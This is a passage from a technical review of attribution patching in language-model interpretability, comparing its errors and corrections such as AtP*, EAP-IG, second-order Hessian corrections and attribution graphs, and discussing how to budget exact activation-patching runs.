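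Zhang and Wang's explanation fits head outputs better. A head's output comes after its softmax, so any error in its estimate must come from later steps, such as layer normalisation, the softmax of later heads and later MLPs. The two explanations also overlap, because a saturated softmax is part of the network downstream of a key. For a key, $H$ includes the curvature of that softmax as well as the curvature of everything after it.

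Zhang and Wang's claim that the quadratic term is always the dominant part of the error is also doubtful. By their figures, it accounts for about 0.23 of head 4.11's error of 0.59, which is less than half. Adding the quadratic term to every estimate reduces the top-5 relative error only from 53.2% to 50.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual prompts, and raises it from 22.3% to 47.5% for Pythia-410M on IOI. In other cases, the term accounts for much more of the error, including most of the typical head's error.

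The two papers also tested different components and measured accuracy differently. Kramár and colleagues studied queries, keys, values, head outputs and neuron outputs, but examined only how well the estimates ranked these components. They say they provide no evidence on how close the estimates are to the exact effects. Zhang and Wang measured the size of the error, but for attention they tested only head outputs, so we can't tell from their results how much error saturation causes for queries and keys.

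Zhang and Wang also didn't test the original version of AtP\*, the corrected method of Kramár and colleagues. Their main comparison omits AtP\*, and a smaller one, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, uses their own implementation, which they describe differently from the original. One of the two original corrections removes the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the results, but they describe it as suppressing gradients from components whose activations move into a different region. The other original correction changes only the scores of queries and keys, so a test on head outputs can't show whether it works.

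### Why false negatives matter more

Attribution patching can score a node too high or too low, and scores that are too low are harder to correct. Researchers often use the estimates to choose which nodes to verify by activation patching. If an unimportant node ranks highly, one patching run shows that its exact effect is small. But an important node that ranks too low is never patched, and the results don't show that it is missing. Researchers could find it by testing further down the list, but to be sure of finding every such node, they would have to return to an exhaustive search.

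The harm also depends on the number of nodes. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could find head 4.11 by verifying the first 27 heads on the list, which takes 27 runs per prompt pair. A neuron proportionally as far down a list of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron nodes would rank about 500 millionth.

This is why Nanda is less worried about patches that start on a steep part of a curve and end on a flat part. Attribution patching will overestimate their effects, but a researcher who checks the top of the list will notice. False positives still use up verification runs, and Kramár and colleagues point out that too many of them can cause important nodes to be missed, just as false negatives do. If a researcher can verify only 100 nodes and 90 of the top 100 are unimportant, an important node ranked 101st will go untested even if its own estimate is accurate.

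False positives matter more when researchers skip verification and use the scores directly, for example to say how much each head contributes, because the size of every error then matters, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The top-5 relative error also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so the figures from 7.4% to 68.7% don't show how often attribution patching would cause a search to miss an important head. However, Zhang and Wang say that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because swapping the names changes those activations the most. If this is common, many of the errors are underestimates, which are more harmful to a search.

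## Which changes to the calculation reduce the error, and what do they cost?

Attribution patching estimates a node's effect from a single slope, taken at the node's base activation. Researchers have tried to improve the estimate by computing part of the network exactly, taking slopes at several points, adding a term for curvature, and changing how the backward pass treats nonlinear functions. One forward pass already gives a node's exact effect, so a correction is useful in a search only if it improves the estimates for many nodes at once, rather than needing a separate run for each.

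### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues call their corrected method AtP\*. It combines a fix for saturated attention with a fix for cancellation.

When we patch a query or a key, the head's attention weights change first, and everything later responds to the new weights. The query-key fix computes the new weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query node $n$, the estimate is

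$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(\text{attn}(n)_{\text{patch}} - \text{attn}(n)_{\text{base}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{attn}(n)},$$

where $\text{attn}(n)$ lists the weights that the query gives to each position. Take the saturated weight from earlier, where a patch moves the score from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.878, but its gradient predicts a fall of only 0.020. If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of weight, ordinary attribution patching gives the node a score of −0.04 and the fix gives −1.76. The second figure is exact if the rest of the network is linear.

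Queries require one more attention calculation, with source queries and base keys. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights of every later query. Recomputing all those weights separately for each key would take work that grows with the cube of the prompt length. But patching one key changes only one score per query, so the other weights stay in the same proportion to each other. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the patch lowers the first to 0.2, the others must rise to 0.48 and 0.32. Rescaling the weights this way makes the work grow with the square of the prompt length, as attention itself does.

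The whole fix takes less computation than two forward passes, so it increases the computation needed for attribution patching by at most about half. In Pythia-12B, it recovered many of the queries and keys that attribution patching had missed. It doesn't improve the estimates for neurons, values or head outputs, and it still treats the softmax of every later head as linear.

### Dropping one layer at a time

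The other part of AtP\*, GradDrop, is for nodes whose effects by different routes nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This removes every route that passes through the layer. With $L$ layers, and $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ for the estimate without layer $\ell$, the score on one prompt pair is

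$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero.

In the earlier example of cancellation, a node had an exact effect of 0.10, but attribution patching estimated a direct part of 1.00 and an indirect part of −0.99, for a total of 0.01. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect part passes through just one of them. Dropping that layer leaves 1.00, dropping the node's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10, which matches the exact effect only by coincidence. With 36 layers, the score would be 0.038, still almost four times the uncorrected estimate. GradDrop is meant to move such nodes up the ranking, but its scores are not generally better estimates of the exact effect.

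GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, where $L$ is the number of layers, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. For the 36 layers of Pythia-12B, that is equivalent to 37 to 72 forward passes per prompt pair, on top of about four for attribution patching. The number of extra passes doesn't depend on the number of nodes, but the added computation can outweigh the benefit. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the total number of passes needed to find the most important nodes, including the runs that verify them. GradDrop never increased the number of false negatives, but when there were none for it to fix, the search took more passes.

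Cancellation tends to vary from one prompt to the next, so the AtP\* paper recommends the full AtP\* only for single prompt pairs. Over a distribution of prompts, it recommends the query-key fix alone for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Averaging slopes along the path

If the slope at the base activation is misleading, we can take slopes at several points on the way to the source activation and average them. This is integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each input feature contributes to a network's output. For a single node, the exact effect is the patch multiplied by the average slope over the whole path:

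$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\, dt.$$

For the metric $h^2$, with $h$ patched from 1 to 3, the slope rises steadily from 2 to 6. Multiplying its average, 4, by the change in $h$, 2, gives the exact effect of 8. In the saturated attention example, averaging the slopes at scores of 6, 4.4, 2.8, 1.2 and −0.4 gives an estimate of −0.779, which is much closer to the exact change of −0.878 than the estimate from the slope at 6 alone.

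The formula assumes that only one node changes and the rest stay at their base values, so each node needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points for each would take 10,240 forward passes and 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes, about a thirtieth of the computation. Integrated gradients in this form can therefore only serve as a standard for judging estimates that take less computation. Zhang and Wang use it this way in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

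In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a version for edges that needs less computation. It moves the whole input along a path instead of one activation. For one prompt pair, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store every component's output.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, for example four-fifths source and one-fifth base, and run the model on the blend.
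3. Run the backward pass and store the gradient at every component's input.
4. Repeat for the other blends, ending with the base prompt itself, and average the gradients.
5. For each edge, multiply the difference between the source and base outputs of the upstream component by the average gradient at the input of the downstream one.

With $m$ blends, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\big(z_u' - z_u\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

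where $z$ and $z'$ are the base and source embeddings, $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. The total is then equivalent to about 16 forward passes, compared with four for attribution patching, whatever the number of edges. In a timing on GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang measured 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG and 1.6 seconds for the uncorrected scores.

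EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the base prompt but not on the blended inputs.

EAP-IG's scores no longer correspond to the effects of patching single nodes. Moving the input changes every node together, so each gradient also reflects changes in the other nodes. In the earlier example, the metric is $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are separate nodes that each go from 0 to 1. Attribution patching correctly gives both a score of 0. If both rise in step with the input, EAP-IG gives each an average slope of about one-half and a score of about 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the effect of patching both.

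This may be an advantage for someone who wants a set of edges that work together. Hanna and colleagues judged EAP-IG by the faithfulness of its circuits and found that it did better than uncorrected scores on many tasks. But a more faithful circuit doesn't mean that the individual scores are closer to the exact effects.

Lin Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the path in *EAP-GP*. A straight path can spend much of its length in flat regions, so their method uses gradients to choose a path that avoids them. The steps can't run in parallel because each one depends on the one before. The evidence for EAP-GP also concerns the faithfulness of circuits.

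### Testing the estimates on learned features

As a compromise between moving one node and moving the whole input, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, interpolate activations inside the model and handle nodes in parallel only if none of them feeds into another. The number of passes grows with the number of interpolation points and the depth of the model, but not with the number of nodes in a layer. They used ten points on Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. If each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream is handled separately, this takes 180 forward and backward passes. Nodes in the same layer can still affect each other's scores if they all move together, because later layers may combine them.

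They needed a fast estimate because there were so many candidates. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of those activations, with 64 features for every coordinate of the residual stream. This gave 32,768 features per activation and nearly 600,000 in all, before separating them by token position. They kept the part of each activation that its autoencoder failed to reproduce, 1% to 15% of the variance, as an additional node. The features and this error node add up to the model's own activation, so the scores describe the original model even though its activations are written in terms of features.

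Marks and colleagues compared estimates from plain attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features and error nodes, but it underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. Nanda had also found effects in the first MLP and the residual stream difficult to estimate in GPT-2 small, so dividing activations into features doesn't remove the problem in early layers.

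They then kept the nodes whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, along with the important edges between them, and called the result a sparse feature circuit. On sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with the first noun, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

They also used such features to repair a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. The classifier had learned to rely on gender, which predicted profession perfectly in its training data. A person inspected the features with the largest estimated effects and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The estimates had evidently found features that mattered,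 though this result doesn't test their accuracy for any single feature.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang restore the second-order term that attribution patching leaves out:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \delta \cdot \nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

We can compute the term we want without computing the whole matrix $H$. We compute the gradient, take its dot product with the patch $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiate that number. The result is $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and its dot product with $\delta$ gives the term.

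In the earlier example, the metric is $h^2$ and $h$ is patched from 1 to 3, a change of 2. The gradient is $2h$, and its product with the change is $4h$, whose derivative is 4. The correction is therefore ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, and adding it to the original estimate of 4 gives the exact effect, 8. The correction is exact for any quadratic metric, because $H$ is then constant and there is no remainder. It also helps when the gradient at the base is zero. Patching $h$ from 0 to 3 has an exact effect of 9, but attribution patching gives an estimate of 0, while the corrected formula gives 9.

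When higher-order terms are large, the correction can increase the error. For the attention score that moves from −2 to 6, the gradient alone gives an estimate of 0.840, close to the true rise of 0.878. The curve bends upwards at −2, so the correction adds 2.56 and the estimate becomes 3.40, almost four times the true rise. The second derivative at −2 does not reflect how the curve flattens further along.

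Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and correct each one:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{K} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

Five steps give 0.907 for the same patch, an error of 3%. For the metric $h^3$ with $h$ patched from 1 to 2, the exact effect is 7, and the estimate is 6 with one step and 6.96 with five. With $K$ steps, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/K^2$, while the computation required is proportional to $K$.

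The table shows some of the errors that Zhang and Wang measured on the five heads with the largest exact effects. The last column is for integrated gradients with a separate path for each head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
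| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The correction works well for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI. For Pythia-410M on the same task, the error more than doubles with one step and falls slightly below that of plain attribution patching with five. The gains on factual prompts are small.

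These results don't match the paper's headline claim that one step reduces the error on the top five heads by 72% to 90%. The error falls by 4% to 62% in twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and task, more than doubles in another, and falls by 92% in the last, Gemma-2-2B on a Greater-Than task that its tokenizer makes unreliable. The median reduction is about 26%. The claimed range instead matches the reduction in the median error over all heads, which fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. Most heads matter little, so a researcher looking for the important ones should expect a much smaller improvement than the paper claims.

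A modest correction can still make a particular head easier to find. Attribution patching missed head 4.11 in GPT-2 small on IOI, but one step raised the head's estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and moved it from 27th place to 12th. The new estimate is still only about half the correct value, and the overall ranking of heads hardly changed.

Both integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Yet on factual prompts in Pythia-410M, they remove only four or five percentage points of a 69% error. On IOI in the same model, increasing integrated gradients from 10 points to 35 left the error slightly higher, at 18.5%. Curvature can't easily explain an error that doesn't shrink with smaller steps. The exact runs and the estimates may not have applied quite the same patch. If so, some of the error that Zhang and Wang ascribe to attribution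 patching would come from that mismatch, especially on factual prompts.

### One correction for every head?

A Hessian-vector product takes one more differentiation than attribution patching, and Zhang and Wang measured running times about 2.8 times as long. But the true correction for a head uses only that head's patch, so correcting 1,024 heads would take 1,024 separate products, each of which needs more compute than the forward pass that gives the exact effect.

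Zhang and Wang describe a way to avoid this, which is to put the patches for all the heads into one product and read off each head's share. With many heads, however, the share for head $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Only the first term on the right comes from patching head $i$ alone. The rest comes from its interactions with the other heads. In the example with the metric $xy$, the joint product adds 0.5 to each node's score, although patching each node separately has no effect. Zhang and Wang make the same objection to EAP-IG.

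It isn't clear which calculation produced the errors in the table, because the main comparison counts computation per head while the appendix describes a single joint calculation. If the errors come from separate products, the method is accurate but too slow for a search over heads. A joint product would be fast, but its scores would include interactions that a single patch would not include.

### Deciding which estimates to distrust

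Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to predict which estimates are wrong. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the metric's name. For head 4.11, the score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174, or about 1.3. It is about 4 for the attention score that moves from 6 to −2. In that case, the warning from the high score is more useful than the correction, because the corrected estimate is still almost nine times too small.

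In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag about 400, of which 144 would have a large error, and it would miss about 18 other large errors.

In the proposed selective correction, a researcher screens every component with attribution patching and corrects only those with a high score $\tilde{R}$. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute. But the 28% leaves out the compute needed for the scores. Computing $\tilde{R}$ already requires $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which is all that the one-step correction needs, so a researcher who has scored every component can correct them all with no extra compute.

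The score could still help decide where to use a method that takes more computation. For a single flagged head, that method should probably be activation patching, which is exact and needs only one forward pass, less computation than a multi-step correction. Zhang and Wang have also worked with Zheng on learning corrections from a few exact measurements, which avoids second derivatives.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

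Some corrections add almost no computation because they keep the single backward pass and change only how it computes gradients through particular functions. The simplest is to treat the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant, which Nanda recommended for large patches. In the earlier example, where a patch moves a two-coordinate stream from (10, 0) to (0, 10), the exact effect is −2 and the ordinary estimate is −1. If we hold the stream's length fixed at 10, the estimate is (−10 − 10) / 10 = −2, which is exact because the two streams have the same length. If the source stream were (0, 5), the estimate would be −1.5 and the exact effect still −2. Kramár and colleagues expect this change to help with the residual stream, but did not test this.

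Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes more of the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes RelP as multiplying the patch by a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network while keeping the total attribution the same from layer to layer. A typical propagation rule replaces a function's slope $f'(z)$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$.

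For $h^2$ at $h = 1$, the slope is 2 and the ratio is 1. Deleting $h$ has an exact effect of −1, which matches the ratio's estimate, while the slope gives −2. But patching $h$ from 1 to 2 has an exact effect of 3, and the slope's estimate of 2 is closer than the ratio's 1. The ratio is the average slope between zero and the base activation, so it works best when the source activation is near zero. It also stays well away from zero for a saturated function with a large output.

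*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives reason to be cautious about both RelP and EAP-IG. On the same examples, their scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. If both methods ranked components accurately by exact effect, they would agree much more. The study didn't compare either method with exact effects, so it can't show which is less accurate. They may also disagree partly because EAP-IG moves the whole input and RelP does not.

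Edin, Csordás and colleagues designed *GIM* (2025) for a different problem with attention. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.495 to each of two positions that carry the same information and 0.01 to a third that carries none, and the values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is then 0.99. If the first position's score falls, most of the weight it loses moves to the second, so the output hardly changes. The output's slope with respect to the first score is only 0.005, but it would be 0.495 without this compensation. GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax to reduce the compensation.

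Removing the first position lowers the output only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the small slope accurately reflected the exact effect of a single patch. A higher score makes sense if we instead want to know which positions the head relies on. This difference may help explain GIM's poor results in the tests by Zhang and Wang. On the five most important heads, its errors were significantly larger than those of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations. But in a smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that GIM is designed to find faithful sets of edges rather than to score single heads accurately.

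### Making the model linear

Another option is to replace the parts of the model that cause the error. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this with attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. It reads the residual stream and reproduces the MLP outputs using sparse features. A feature in one layer can write directly to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

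To study one prompt, they add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, so that the two models give the same result on that prompt. They then freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. With those fixed and the MLPs gone, the path from one feature's output to the next feature's input is linear.

Suppose two features have activations of 1.5 and 1, and they reach a third feature with weights of 2 and −0.5. If an error term contributes 0.3, the third feature's input is 3 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8. These three terms are the edges of the graph. They are exact contributions because the input is their sum, and a gradient recovers them without approximation. One backward pass from a feature gives all the edges into it, so the number of passes depends on how many features the researcher traces.

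The main drawback is having to train the transcoder. The results also describe a substitute model, which matches the original on one prompt but may respond differently when something changes, so researchers still need to test a graph by intervening on the original. The graph's edges measure direct contributions, not the total effect of patching a feature, because the features in between are still nonlinear and can switch on or off.

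Freezing attention leaves out a particularly large part of the mechanism in a task like IOI, because the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. A graph could therefore show the name movers copying "Mary" without showing why they attended to that name.

### Comparing the corrections

These corrections were tested in different ways, so their results aren't directly comparable. Kramár and colleagues measured how much compute a method needs to find the nodes with the largest exact effects, Zhang and Wang mainly measured the size of the error, and Hanna and colleagues measured whether the selected edges preserve the model's behaviour. An attribution graph describes contributions inside a different model. A method that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another, as GIM did. The table gives the compute each correction needs for one prompt pair, in addition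 to the four or so forward passes that attribution patching takes.

| Method | Extra cost | What it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key fix | Under 2 forward passes | Saturated attention when patching queries and keys | Kramár and colleagues: many fewer missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B |
| GradDrop | Up to one backward pass per layer | Cancellation between routes | Kramár and colleagues: finds badly ranked neurons on one prompt pair, less benefit over many |
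| EAP-IG, five blends | About 12 forward passes | Flat slope on the base prompt | Hanna and colleagues: more faithful circuits on many tasks in GPT-2 small |
| EAP-GP | Several forward and backward passes in sequence | Flat stretches of the path | More faithful circuits |
| Integrated gradients inside the model | Points × depth | Underestimates in early layers | Marks and colleagues: more accurate for features in Pythia-70M |
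| Integrated gradients for each node | Points × nodes | Any smooth curvature | Zhang and Wang: large gains on IOI, small ones on factual prompts, and dearer than exact patching |
| Second-order correction, one step | One more differentiation, jointly or for each node | Moderate curvature | Zhang and Wang: 19.8% to 8.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, but 22.3% to 47.5% for Pythia-410M |
| RelP | Almost none | Misleading slopes of nonlinear functions | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*: weak agreement with EAP-IG |
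| GIM | Almost none | Attention that shifts to a duplicate | Zhang and Wang: lower median error in one test, higher error on the top heads |
| Attribution graphs | Training a transcoder, then one backward pass per traced feature | Nonlinearity between features | Exact direct contributions, but only in the substitute model |

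## How should a limited number of exact interventions be spent?

Even a corrected estimate can be wrong, so researchers usually reserve some compute for activation patching. Most use it on the nodes with the highest estimates. Using some of it on randomly chosen nodes instead can make sense, either to check for large effects that the estimates missed or to learn how far off the estimates tend to be.

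### Ranking first, then verifying

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all the nodes by the absolute value of their estimated effect, then verify them one at a time, starting with the largest. As an invented example, suppose there are five nodes and enough compute to verify three.

| Node | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 |
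| C | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With three runs, the researcher patches A, D and C. D is a false positive, and the researcher misses B, which has the second-largest effect and would have been found with one more run.

Researchers also use this workflow outside activation patching. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that make a model follow instructions. They copied the weights of one head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into the base model and measured how much this restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. Testing every neuron of Llama-2-13B this way took about 1.77 million seconds, or 20 days, while a gradient estimate of the same effects took 28 seconds. They therefore screened neurons with the gradient and checked the best candidates with exact replacement.

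The screening missed many of the most important heads and neurons. In three Llama models, the gradient's top 20 heads included 66% to 68% of the true top 20. Its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the true top 1,000 in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter one, so verifying only those 1,000 in the larger model would miss about half of the neurons that matter most. The missed neurons may mostly rank near the bottom of the true top 1,000, which would make the loss less serious. Estimates for weights may also be more or less accurate than estimates for activations. Still, these figures are a good reason to verify more nodes than one hopes to find.

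### The cost of finding the K largest effects

Kramár and colleagues measure a search by the number of forward passes it needs to verify the $K$ nodes with the largest exact effects. This includes the passes for the estimates and one run for every node down to the last of the $K$:

$$\text{cost}(K) = \text{cost of estimates} + \text{lowest rank among the true top } K.$$

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by exact effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching. The other 19 of the 20 most important heads were all in the estimated top 20. Finding the true top seven by patching heads in the estimated order therefore takes 27 verification runs, plus the equivalent of about four forward passes for the estimates, for a total of about 31 per prompt pair. Patching heads in the true order would take seven runs. Patching them in random order would take $K(N+1)/(K+1)$ runs on average, or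 about 127 in this case, where $N$ is the number of heads and $K$ is the number to be found.

Finding the top 20 also takes 31 passes, so a single badly ranked head adds passes to every search that has to include it. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues also measured how many passes it takes to find only 90% of the top $K$. In this example, that means finding 18 of the top 20 heads, which takes at most 24 passes.

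To compare methods across many values of $K$, they divide each method's cost by the oracle's and take a geometric mean of the ratios, weighted by $1/K$. For the two ratios above, 31/7 = 4.4 and 31/20 = 1.55, the weighted mean is 3.4. The weights make the range from 10 to 100 nodes count about as much as the range from 100 to 1,000. For a researcher who wants only the top ten nodes, the cost at $K = 10$ is more useful than the mean, because a method with a good mean can still be slow to find the first few nodes.

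Calculating any of these costs requires knowing the exact effect of every node. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare methods in an experiment, but not to decide when to stop a new search.

### What the experiments found

Kramár and colleagues ran the comparison on four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and ranked attention nodes separately from neurons. They used three single prompt pairs: the Barcelona and Beijing pair, an IOI pair and the pair of unrelated passages. They also used two distributions, the set of 120 IOI pairs and a set testing the choice between "a" and "an" in sentences such as "I want one boat. Can you pick up a boat for me?" The second set paired each of ten nouns that take "a" with each of ten that take "an", giving 100 pairs.

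On the single pairs, attribution patching needed fewer passes than the grouped methods, and both needed fewer than patching nodes in random order. The differences can be very large for neurons. Pythia-12B has about 5 million neuron nodes on the Barcelona prompt, so finding the ten with the largest effects takes about 4.7 million runs on average in random order, compared with ten runs with a perfect ranking.

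The comparison is probably slightly biased towards the grouped methods, because Kramár and colleagues tried many settings for them, such as block sizes from 2 to 250, and kept the ones that needed the least computation. Someone searching a new model can't choose the block size that way. Attribution patching has no settings to choose.

AtP\* found some nodes much sooner than uncorrected attribution patching did. At 90% recall, it still ranked a small minority of nodes badly. AtP\* can still look more compute-intensive on average than the query-key fix alone, because GradDrop requires extra backward passes.

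Attribution patching still did well over distributions of prompts, especially with the query-key fix. Subsampling was more competitive in this setting, because verifying a node takes one run for each prompt pair.

These experiments support attribution patching for finding fine-grained nodes, but they leave some uses untested. Kramár and colleagues tested only Pythia models on a handful of prompts, and nearly all of their results are for noising. When they tried denoising on the IOI distribution, AtP\* did notably worse, and they couldn't satisfactorily explain why. They also scored nodes by their average effect, which makes specialised nodes, a few of which they saw, look less important. For example, if a node has an effect of 1.2 when the answer is one particular name out of six equally common ones, and no effect otherwise, its average is only 0.2.

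### When grouped searches are still useful

A grouped search doesn't rely on gradients, so it is a reasonable choice when the gradient is unreliable or the number of nodes is modest. *HydraHead* (2026) uses a simple version for attention heads, patching all the heads in a layer at once and then patching heads individually in the layers that showed an effect. In a model with 28 layers of 16 heads, this takes 28 runs for the layers and, if ten layers remain, 160 for their heads. The total is 188 runs, compared with 448 for patching every head individually. As with other blocks, two heads with opposite effects in the same layer can cancel out and be missed. *HydraHead* describes attribution patching as accurate enough for ranking the top heads but not for measuring the size of their effects.

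*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to subsampling. It switches off random sets of heads, measures how performance changes, and looks for a few heads that could explain all the measurements. Suppose performance falls by 1 when heads 1 and 2 are off and doesn't change when heads 2 and 3 are off. The simplest explanation is that head 1 has the whole effect, although heads 2 and 3 could instead have effects of 0.5 and −0.5, which would leave 0.5 for head 1.

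This method balances its random sets so that each head is switched off about equally often, because purely random sets would test some heads much more than others. In theory, it needs far fewer measurements than there are heads if only a few heads matter and the effect of switching off several is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Blocks and Hierarchical are fast under similar conditions, so heads that strongly back each other up could mislead all three methods.

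### How large could a missed effect be?

After verifying the nodes at the top of the list, a researcher may want to know whether any important ones are left further down. Kramár and colleagues check for this by patching random subsets of the remaining nodes. This gives an upper confidence bound, a value that the largest missed effect is unlikely to exceed.

1. Set aside the nodes with the highest estimates. They set aside the top 1,024 according to AtP\*.
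2. Patch many random subsets of the rest, and measure the effect of each subset.
3. For each node $n$, calculate the subsampling estimate $d_n$, and use the spread of the measurements to find its standard error $s_n$.
4. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and test, for each node, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least $\theta$ in size.
5. Find the smallest $\theta$ at which the data reject this hypothesis for every node.

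The test compares the gap between $\theta$ and the estimate with the standard error:

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |d_n|}{s_n}.$$

With plenty of data, 99% confidence requires this to be at least 2.33. The bound is therefore approximately

$$\theta = \max_n \big(|d_n| + 2.33\, s_n\big).$$

A node with an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03 has an upper bound of 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09. If no other node has a higher bound, the researcher can be 99% confident that no remaining node has an effect above 0.09.

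Even with millions of nodes, each tested at 99% confidence, the check gives false reassurance at most 1% of the time. For that to happen, some node must have an effect of at least $\theta$ and every test must reject, including the test on that node, which wrongly rejects at most 1% of the time.

The resulting bound is loose. Even if none of a million nodes has any effect, random noise will give one of them an estimate of about five standard errors, and the bound will be about seven standard errors. With a standard error of 0.03, the bound would be about 0.2. Lowering it to 0.1 would require a standard error of 0.014. If each subset contains 1% of the nodes and the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, each node must then appear in about 1,300 subsets, which takes about 130,000 runs. That is about an eighth of the runs needed to patch every node, but much more than most researchers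 would do for verification.

The check is more efficient over a distribution of prompt pairs, because each run can use a different pair. In experiments with Pythia-12B, checking a distribution this way took far less compute than verifying 1,024 nodes on every pair. In one case where AtP\* had missed a node with a fairly large effect, the bound leveled off at that effect reasonably early. In another case, where AtP\* had missed no large effects, the bound kept falling with more runs.

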